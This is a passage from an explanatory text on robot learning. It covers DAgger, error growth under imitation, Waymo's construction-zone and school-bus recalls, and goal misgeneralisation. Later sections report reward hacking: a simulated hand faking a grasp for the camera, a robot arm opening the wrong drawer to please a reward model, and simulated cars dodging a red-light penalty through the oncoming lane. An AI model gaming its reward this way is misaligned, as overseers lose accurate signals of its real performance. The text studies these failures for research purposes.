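Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The robot first learns a policy from ordinary demonstrations. It then drives with that policy while a teacher, who is not in control, gives the steering angle they would have chosen at each moment. Training on these corrections together with the earlier recordings produces a new policy. After several rounds, the data include situations at the edge of the road and the steering the teacher would use to return from it.

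Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space where karts can fall off. The policy used a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and set the steering five times a second. Policies that learned only from a human player's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. Bagnell reports three to four falls per lap for plain copying and nearly none for DAgger.

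In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well away. A policy that only copied it often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the recordings contained no example of getting out of that position. The policies that trained over several rounds also got stuck there, but learned from corrections how to get free.

In theory, DAgger reduces the extra cost to about uTε, but only if a single policy can fit all the accumulated examples. Otherwise ε stays large. Bagnell reports such a failure in a drone that learned to fly through a dense forest. It flew nearly as well as a human pilot, but it would sometimes dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit the same tree sideways while avoiding the next one. The policy had no memory, and once the tree was out of view, the camera image didn't show whether a sideways move was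 safe. More corrections from the teacher could not have supplied that information.

DAgger also requires somebody to provide the right action for thousands of situations, and the robot has to make mistakes to learn how to recover from them, which is acceptable in a video game but not on a public road. Ross and colleagues let the teacher take the controls part of the time in early rounds, which reduces the danger but also leaves fewer mistakes to correct. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, because the policy is trained from the start in situations that its own actions produce. Most of that training takes place in simulation, however, and the Delft racing team found that simulation predicted crashes less accurately than it predicted lap times.

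### Small errors in continuous actions

Counting mistakes works for choices such as "left" or "right", but for continuous actions such as steering angles, the size of the error matters. If the driver turned the wheel by 7 degrees and the policy returns 7.01, that counts as a mistake. The policy then makes a mistake at nearly every step, so ε is close to 1 and the limit is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small errors in imitating a demonstrator can grow exponentially, even in a system that seems harmless. Their main result assumes that the demonstrator acts smoothly and consistently and that the robot is stable, meaning that the effect of any small push dies away by itself.

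A simplified version of their argument uses one number, x, for the robot's distance from the demonstrator's path:

next x = s·ρ·x + a

Here a is the policy's correction, ρ is a number slightly above 1, and s is either +1 or −1. The demonstrator never left the path, so the recordings contain only x = 0 and are consistent with either value of s. Suppose the policy corrects in proportion to the deviation, with a = k·x. Each step then multiplies the deviation by k + ρ if s is +1, and by k − ρ if s is −1. Choosing k = −ρ removes the deviation in one step in the first case but more than doubles its size at every step in the second. Whatever k is, at least one of the two factors has a size of ρ or more. The best compromise is to make no correction, but with ρ = 1.05, a deviation of 1 centimetre then grows to 1.3 metres in 100 steps.

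The robot in this example is unstable, since its deviation grows if the policy does nothing. The full proof needs at least two dimensions and uses pairs of systems in which doing nothing would be safe. A policy that closely copies the demonstrator in the directions the recordings cover makes one of the two systems unstable in a direction the recordings do not cover. The error in use is then at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error on the recordings, where H is the number of steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. If the robot itself may be unstable, the factor can be 2^H, or about a thousand after ten steps.

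The result is a worst case, so it shows that such tasks exist, not that all tasks are like this. It holds when the training procedure has no information about the robot's physics, there is no practice or further teaching after the demonstrations, and the recordings stay close to a narrow set of paths. For stable robots, the policy must also be smooth, depend only on the present situation, and have the same amount of randomness everywhere. For unstable robots, the result holds for every kind of policy, so changing the network does not help if training uses only the recordings.

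Some common practices in robotics break one of these conditions. For example, a robot may carry out a short sequence of actions before responding to new sensor readings. Chi and colleagues used this method to keep a robot to one side of an obstacle. It also stops the policy from amplifying its own deviation at every step, as long as the robot is stable without the policy's corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their difficult systems and found that ordinary copying went further and further off course. Diffusion policies, which sample their actions, did better, especially when they carried out four or eight actions at a time. Sampling can therefore help even when the demonstrator has only one way of doing the task.

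Random actions did better than every learned policy in that simulation. As training by ordinary copying continued, the policy's error on held-out recordings fell but its error in use rose, so an engineer who watched only the held-out error would have concluded that the policy was improving.

Another remedy is to make the recordings more varied. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses adding noise to the actions in some demonstrations, so that the recordings include small deviations and the demonstrator's response to them. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, if the recordings are spread widely enough and the demonstrator reliably returns to the path, plain copying is enough to keep error growth roughly proportional to the number of steps.

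### Other people react to the robot

All these results treat the surroundings as responding to the robot in a fixed way. On a street, the surroundings include people who are trying to predict what the car will do while its software predicts what they will do, so each side's behaviour depends on its forecast of the other.

Suppose a driverless car is about to merge in front of a van. If its software assumes that the van will hold its speed whatever the car does, the car may wait at the end of the ramp for a gap that never comes. If the software assumes that the van will always brake, the car will cut in and leave the van's driver to prevent a crash. The software needs to predict how the van will respond if the car starts to move over now. Recordings of human traffic only show how people responded to moves that human drivers made, when they believed the other driver was human.

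People also learn from experience with robots. For example, drivers in a city might let a merging car in 70% of the time when engineers collect training data. If driverless cars always back off when somebody closes the gap, local drivers may notice, and the figure might fall to 40%. The policy's forecasts would then be worse because drivers had adapted to it, even though the policy was frozen and the roads were the same.

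Two robots can have similar trouble with each other. If two cars with the same cautious policy reach a junction together, each may wait for the other to go first. A small random delay in each car would usually break the deadlock, but it would make the process somewhat less predictable. Each robot still has to take the other party into account. The racing drone Swift could not detect its opponents and lost four races through collisions with them.

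In their 2016 article *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars*, the lawyer Harry Surden and the roboticist Mary-Anne Williams examine the problem from the pedestrian's point of view. They argue that people avoid a great deal of harm by anticipating one another's movements. People do this by looking for signs of attention and intention, and by using what psychologists call theory of mind, in which they draw on their own mental states to estimate what someone else is thinking and is likely to do next. Until recently, a machine that shared space with people either moved freely under a human driver, like a car, or moved under computer control along a fixed path, like a lift. A driverless car moves freely without a human driver, and Surden and Williams expect people's usual methods of prediction to work less well on it. They consider how the law could encourage designers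 to make such machines more predictable.

A pedestrian at a crossing urgently needs to know whether the car has detected them and whether it will stop, but not its whole trajectory. Braking early and noticeably helps them judge both. In the terms of Dragan and colleagues, this makes the motion more legible, though it may be less efficient than braking late.

Machines can also fail to predict what people will do. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the history of her movement each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing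 outside a crosswalk. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into freeway sections closed for construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the fullest account of the first incidents. On 11 April, and five more times on 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its service recognised and responded to closures.

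On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

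Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception fault, and distribution shift is an obvious possible cause because cones and temporary signs come in many arrangements. It is a different fault if a car recognises the zone but enters anyway because it has ranked something else as more dangerous.

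Waymo did not state in its filings whether the fault lay in learned or hand-written parts of the system. It left the field for the cause blank in both the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, and the July version. A learned part could plausibly be at fault because Waymo trains its main driving model end to end, but the service also depends on maps, checks of the planned trajectory and staff who decide where the cars may go. The case therefore shows how a fleet with learned parts can fail, but does not establish that learning caused the failure.

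Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The update improved the recognition of freeway construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be in one. In the uTε formula, the first two changes reduce ε, the rate of mistakes, while slowing down reduces u, the harm that follows a mistake. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one.

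Sources differ on when freeway service resumed. According to the recall report, Waymo "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that freeway rides came back gradually from late July. Both dates could be right if the June date includes driving without passengers, but that is a guess. The recall report is the better source for when Waymo cars returned to freeways, because it is the company's own filing.

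The incidents continued on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. Officers in this position signal by moving their car, and most human drivers would understand the signal.

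On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covers the company's permits for both commercial deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The spokesperson added that the new incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions after the events of 18 May. The June remedy had therefore not eliminated the behaviour, although the new entries may have had a different cause.

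Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere else it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo told ABC News that the incidents the DMV cited had caused no injuries or collisions (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). As of 18 November, its cars were still carrying passengers on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to California's freeways without specialists behind the wheel. The DMV had given no date for a decision.

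### One policy in thousands of vehicles

Five of the six entries in Phoenix happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. One would expect such clusters from cars that run the same software, because when one car misreads a closure, the next to arrive is likely to misread it too.

Errors shared by a whole fleet can concentrate danger in one place without changing the average error rate. Suppose that 100 human drivers pass a road closure, each with an independent 1% chance of driving into it. On average one driver will enter, and seven or more will do so at only about one closure in 14,000. Now suppose that 100 cars share a policy that misreads one closure in a hundred, and that every car misreads the same ones. The average is still one car per closure, so the average rate per mile would be the same for both groups. But at 99 closures out of 100 no car enters, and at the remaining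 one all 100 do, which puts the construction crew there in far more danger.

Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. Two Waymo cars approach the same cones in different lanes, at different moments and behind different trucks, so one may enter the closure and the other may not. The recall report does not give the number of cars that passed the same closures correctly, so it can't be used to calculate how strongly the errors were linked. Human drivers' errors are not fully independent either, since a badly placed sign can mislead dozens of them in an evening, but the sign's effect is local, whereas a fault in shared software can appear wherever the fleet operates. Such a fault can exist even though Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes is well below that of human drivers, as the company's trouble with stopped school buses also showed.

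Shared software also lets a company act on one car's mistake across the fleet. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists this single encounter as the event behind a recall of 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the encounter, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the fleet off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The cars' response to deep water had not yet changed, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

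## Software updates and learning in service

Waymo can keep its cars off flooded roads by changing a map, but changing how they respond to deep water takes new software. An update may change how thousands of cars behave within days, but their goal of taking a passenger to an address stays the same. People who learned how the cars handle a junction by watching them for months may have to learn again.

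Some of these changes are deliberate. Drivers may not cross a double yellow line, but they may not obstruct traffic either. A person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will usually cross the line to get past, and Waymo's cars now do the same, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Other changes surprise the engineers who made the update.

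### How behaviour changes after deployment

In online learning, each robot updates its own parameters while it works, so two identical drones come to behave differently if one spends its first month in sea wind and the other in a warehouse. In fleet retraining, the robots' parameters stay fixed while they work, and engineers use recordings from all of them to train a new version for the whole fleet. Engineers can also replace one component, such as the software that predicts what other road users will do, and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

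Driverless taxis change through retraining and component replacement. In the system Waymo described in 2025, a program called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings, and better alternatives become training data for the next version. In its recall reports of 2025 and 2026, Waymo estimated that every car with the affected software had the defect, as one would expect if no car learns on its own. Racing drones such as Swift also undergo further training after their first real flights, on a smaller scale.

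Research on drones usually limits online learning to a small part of the controller. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology published one such method, Neural-Fly, in 2022. It uses a neural network trained before the flight to supply a few basic patterns of aerodynamic force. In the air, the drone changes only the weight of each pattern, so it can adapt to the wind without changing the network.

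### Why retraining changes more than engineers intend

A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training on one of them can change its output in another. The simplest case is a model whose output is a weighted sum of features, f(x) = w·x. If the output for a training example x is too low by an amount e, one training step changes the weights to

new w = w + η·e·x

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In any other situation x′, the output then changes by

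η·e·(x·x′)

The factor x·x′ measures how much the two situations' features overlap. If they share none, the factor is zero and the output for x′ stays the same. For a small training step, a neural network follows nearly the same formula, with the sensitivity of the output to each parameter in place of the features.

Suppose a car scores each stopped vehicle ahead of it, waits if the score is above 0.5, and otherwise drives round it. Being large adds 0.6 to a vehicle's score and having flashing lights adds 0.3, so the car waits behind delivery trucks (0.6) and fire engines with their lights flashing (0.9). Passengers complain about waiting behind the trucks, so engineers retrain the model only on recordings of delivery trucks until a truck scores 0.1. None of those trucks had flashing lights, so retraining changes only the weight for large vehicles, from 0.6 to 0.1. A fire engine with its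 lights flashing now scores 0.4 and the car drives round it, although nobody intended to change how the car treats fire engines.

Researchers call the severe form of this effect catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums involving 1 and then on sums involving 2. The network soon got the first set wrong.

The usual remedy is to mix old recordings with the new ones. If the engineers had included old recordings of fire engines, training could have raised the weight for flashing lights to 0.8, which gives a truck 0.1 and a fire engine 0.9. Other methods penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, or freeze most of the network. But old recordings help preserve performance only in the situations they contain, and a fleet meets many rare situations that nobody has thought to keep recordings of.

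A team can also discard the old parameters and train a new network on all the recordings. This avoids forgetting in the strict sense, but the new network may still behave differently from the old one in conditions that the usual tests do not cover. D'Amour and colleagues produced such differences by changing little more than the random seed.

### The August release and the school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 shows how a change to one component can alter what an untouched component does. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the bus moves again. (The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus.)

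Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA. Its system already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on past the flashing lights to clear the way.

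For example, suppose the rule moves the car if the estimated probability that the bus is about to pull away is above 50%. If the old method estimated 30% for a bus loading children and the new method estimates 60%, the car will now move when it previously would not have, although the rule is the same. This can happen even if the new method is more accurate on average across all vehicles.

The recall report does not state whether the new prediction method came from retraining. A hand-written change could have had the same effect.

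The first event that Waymo links to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove round the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off. A video of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo said that the bus had blocked a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, the Atlanta incident had a different cause from the fault.

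In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing stopped school buses at a higher rate. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises staying still for a school bus over clearing the way for another vehicle. Waymo does not mention reversing the August change to prediction, so the fix may be in a different part of the system from the change that triggered the fault.

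Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed the report on 10 December, by which time all 3,067 affected vehicles had the fix. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

### What happened after the fix

Most of the evidence comes from Austin, where the school district has cameras on its buses. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district called the updates "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required" and demanded that Waymo stop driving at the times of day when children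 use the buses. Waymo refused because it considered its recent fixes sufficient, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Those five cases are weak evidence that the fix had failed. The last of the 19 passes was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the update, and Waymo linked a citation from that day to the original fault. The cars may not have had the new software yet. A pass on 1 December, which CBT News mentions in *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*, is stronger evidence because every car had the update by then.

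The district had counted 24 illegal passes by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, though Education Week (2026) gives 23. Based on the higher figure, the rate fell from about 1.5 passes a week before the letter to about 0.6 in the eight weeks after it, which included the winter holidays. The fix probably reduced the illegal passes, but it did not end them.

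One reason may be that the passes had several causes. Waymo attributed 12 citations across its whole fleet to the fault, but Austin alone had counted 19 passes, so at least seven of Austin's cases were not among Waymo's 12. In the videos NewsNation describes, some cars stopped briefly and then drove round the bus, which matches the fault in the recall. Others did not stop at all, or passed the first stop arm and halted beside the bus.

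On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car was travelling towards the bus on a road without a central divider and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied. Nobody was hurt.

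In this case the car's behaviour depended on an employee in another state, whose answer nobody could have predicted by inspecting the car's software. The wrong answer is only part of the explanation, because the car needed to ask only because its own system had not determined whether the signals were active. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the case in its headline. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and in November 2026 the agency was still investigating the Austin incidents.

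NHTSA has looked more closely at the updates themselves. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo for the software version in each incident, every relevant design change since March 2020 and the criteria that remote assistants use. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

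Most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but this does not show that the rate went up. The August fault was on the road for about two months before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car that passes a school bus is cited only if somebody records it.

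Comparisons with human drivers have the same gap. Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing school buses between August and late November 2025, nearly all to human drivers. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's record at school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers to begin with. Settling this would require knowing how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus, a figure NHTSA has requested.

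### What a designer can foresee

In *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (2016), the lawyer Matt Scherer argued, in the context of autonomous weapons, that designers cannot predict what a learning machine will do. Its behaviour depends partly on its experience after it leaves the factory, which even careful designers can neither control nor predict.

In Scherer's hypothetical example, a learning weapon is used in a region where snipers often used houses of a certain kind. In another city, it fires on a similar house and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who can operate one howitzer can operate any other of the same model, but for this weapon they would need to know both how the model works and learns ("type training") and what that particular machine has learned so far ("unit familiarity").

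The argument is sound for a robot with unrestricted online learning but not for a frozen model, because every car with the same release has the same parameters. A car's individual history therefore adds no information about what its policy has learned. The howitzer comparison works again, but only until the next release. Someone who had studied how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses in July 2025 would have been badly prepared to predict their behaviour in October.

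With a frozen model, the designers are also in a better position than Scherer supposes, because they choose the training recordings and the new version is a file they can test before the public encounters it. Waymo could in principle have found the school-bus fault in August. To do so, its engineers needed a test in which the new prediction method and the old priority rule operated together at a school bus, but they did not need to predict a car's future experience.

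Freezing the model can affect legal responsibility. Scherer explains that courts have often declined to hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen, although many American states have moved away from that rule. A company that had the finished software for weeks has a weaker case that the harm was unforeseeable than one whose robot learned something on the road. The company still cannot foresee every situation its cars will meet, and freezing the model does not help with that.

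The ethicist Wendell Wallach argued in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016) that each corrected error and each new feature can alter a system's behaviour in ways that only more testing will reveal. He doubted that any military could afford this testing for systems under constant revision, and considered it impossible to retest a system that never stops learning. The second claim is too broad, because engineers can test a drone across its whole range of adjustments before it flies if it can change only a few numbers within fixed limits. But a robot that can change any parameter will be different by the time the testers finish, which is one reason aviation regulators have started with frozen models.

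### Regression testing and staged release

Software companies look for unintended changes by regression testing, which means running the new version through tests that the old one passed. The total score can hide new failures. Suppose the old version passes 950 of 1,000 driving scenarios and the new one passes 970. The new version may have fixed 40 failures and introduced 20 others. Engineers need to examine those 20 before release, since one of them could involve a school bus.

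A regression test finds a fault only if somebody included the right situation and checked the right thing. Waymo's cars often slowed down or stopped for the bus and made the mistake afterwards, so a test that ended once the car had stopped would have counted as a pass. Simulations built from recordings are also weak because recorded traffic does not react when the new version drives differently from the old one.

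In early December 2025, Austin's school district let Waymo test two cars for four hours in a parking lot with seven school buses from different manufacturers. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. Koopman thinks school buses may be especially hard for systems trained end to end, because the buses are fairly rare and a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post, but he does not claim that this caused Waymo's violations. He adds that if the failures were new in autumn 2025, different software drove the earlier safe miles, which makes those miles weaker evidence of the new version's safety.

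Companies can limit the damage from faults that testing misses by releasing software in stages. They install it in a few vehicles, watch for trouble and then add more. This works well for common faults and poorly for rare ones. NHTSA put the fleet's driving in autumn 2025 at about two million miles a week, which makes about 14.6 million miles between the first of the 12 citations and the last, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had tried the August release on 5% of the fleet for one week, those cars would have driven 100,000 miles. The chance of at least one citation would have been

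1 − exp(−100,000 / 1,200,000) ≈ 8%

For a 95% chance of revealing the fault, the cars would have had to drive about 3.6 million miles, nearly two weeks of driving by the entire fleet. The cars went wrong more often than citations show, so close monitoring could have revealed the fault sooner. The August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and Waymo knows of no event from this fault before 22 September. A trial in the summer holidays could have covered any number of miles without meeting a school bus running its route.

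A staged release also depends on somebody noticing the fault. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses had cameras, while Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a car go past.

When an update is a safety fix, releasing it in stages leaves the old fault for longer in the cars updated last. Installing the November fix everywhere at once would have risked a new error in 3,067 cars. Waymo instead took 12 days, and the five violations that Austin recorded in that time were probably a result of the staged release.

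## Whether the goal itself stays fixed

A learning robot's "goal" can refer to three different things, and training fixes them to different degrees. A passenger's address is fixed, but in other senses the goal may be uncertain as well as the means.

The intended goal is what people want, for example that a robot arm open the middle drawer. The training objective might be a score that a program gives to a video of the arm. The apparent goal is the goal that best explains what the trained policy does. If the arm neatly opens the upper drawer whatever the instruction, its apparent goal is to open the upper drawer. An apparent goal is an observer's description, and it can be accurate even if no part of the network represents a goal.

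### Satisfying the reward in an unintended way

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies without a hand-written reward. A person watched pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour and picked the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal. A model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

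The same post describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges estimate depth. The intended goal was to grasp the object, but the objective rewarded appearing to grasp it from one angle.

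Engineers now often replace the human judge with a reward model, a network that scores a robot's attempt from camera images and the instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated arm to open a middle drawer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the arm opened the wrong drawer more often, up by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward was the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. Results were similar on a real arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before this training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

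The cause lies in how this kind of training shifts probability between outcomes. In the ideal case, where training also penalises moving too far from the original policy,

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β allows a larger shift. Suppose that an arm succeeds in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14% and achieves little in the remaining 69%. Let the average scores be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, with β = 0.5. The new probabilities are then about 32%, 21% and 47%. Both kinds of drawer-opening become more common, even though success has the highest score, because both score far better than the fumbling they replace. An engineer who watched only the success rate would see nothing wrong. Luo and colleagues removed the effect by redrawing each video with every object that the instruction did not name back in its original position. Opening the upper drawer then no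 longer looked like progress.

Simulated cars exploited a similar gap in a hand-written reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, in which one policy controls all the moving vehicles. A vehicle lost points for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove round it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which counted as a violation in the test but not in training. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction on red.

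Designers can sometimes find such gaps in advance. A common driving score compares a planned path with paths that human raters have judged, but only at 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Between those times, the planned path can stray without lowering the score. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore checks the path at every second from 1 to 5 during training.

### The drone that did not attack its operator

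One of the best-known stories about an exploited reward describes something that never happened. In 2023, news outlets reported that a US Air Force drone had killed its human operator in a simulation, based on a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. In the version retold in IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human made the final decision on each attack. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes Hamilton's account that the drone killed the operator for getting in its way and, after training that penalised this, destroyed the operator's communication tower instead.

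Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and that the scenario was a hypothetical thought experiment. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations", according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. The story is therefore not evidence of what a trained drone would do. It is right that a penalty for one loophole can leave another open, but the cars in Tartu's simulated oncoming lanes are better evidence of this because they were actually trained.

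### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong target

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in simple video games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places after training, the character still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

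The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the character would have died or got stuck. Training could not distinguish the two possible goals, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end required the same movements. An observer who initially thought the two goals equally likely would still think so after a million training levels. On a level with the coin in the middle, the goals call for different movements. If a coin-seeker would run past the coin 5% of the time and an end-seeker 90% of the time, a single run past it raises the probability that the character is an end-seeker from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%.

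Other games gave similar results. A simulated mouse that had always found its cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another policy learned to reach a yellow line and was then given a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over only the last fifth of the level taught the policy to find them anywhere.

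Robots make the same kind of mistake. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models in simulation. They swapped the requested object with another and left the instruction unchanged. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 attempts.

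The researchers measured which parts of the image π0.5 linked to the object's name and found that the link had moved to the object's new position, so the model had not simply failed to find it. The instruction can influence the arm through the processed image or directly, and they blocked the network connections for each route in turn. On a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So π0.5 did use the object's real position, but an association between the instruction and the old place usually outweighed it. In the older model π0, the link to the name did not follow the object, so its failures look more like failures of perception.

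### Copying without a written goal

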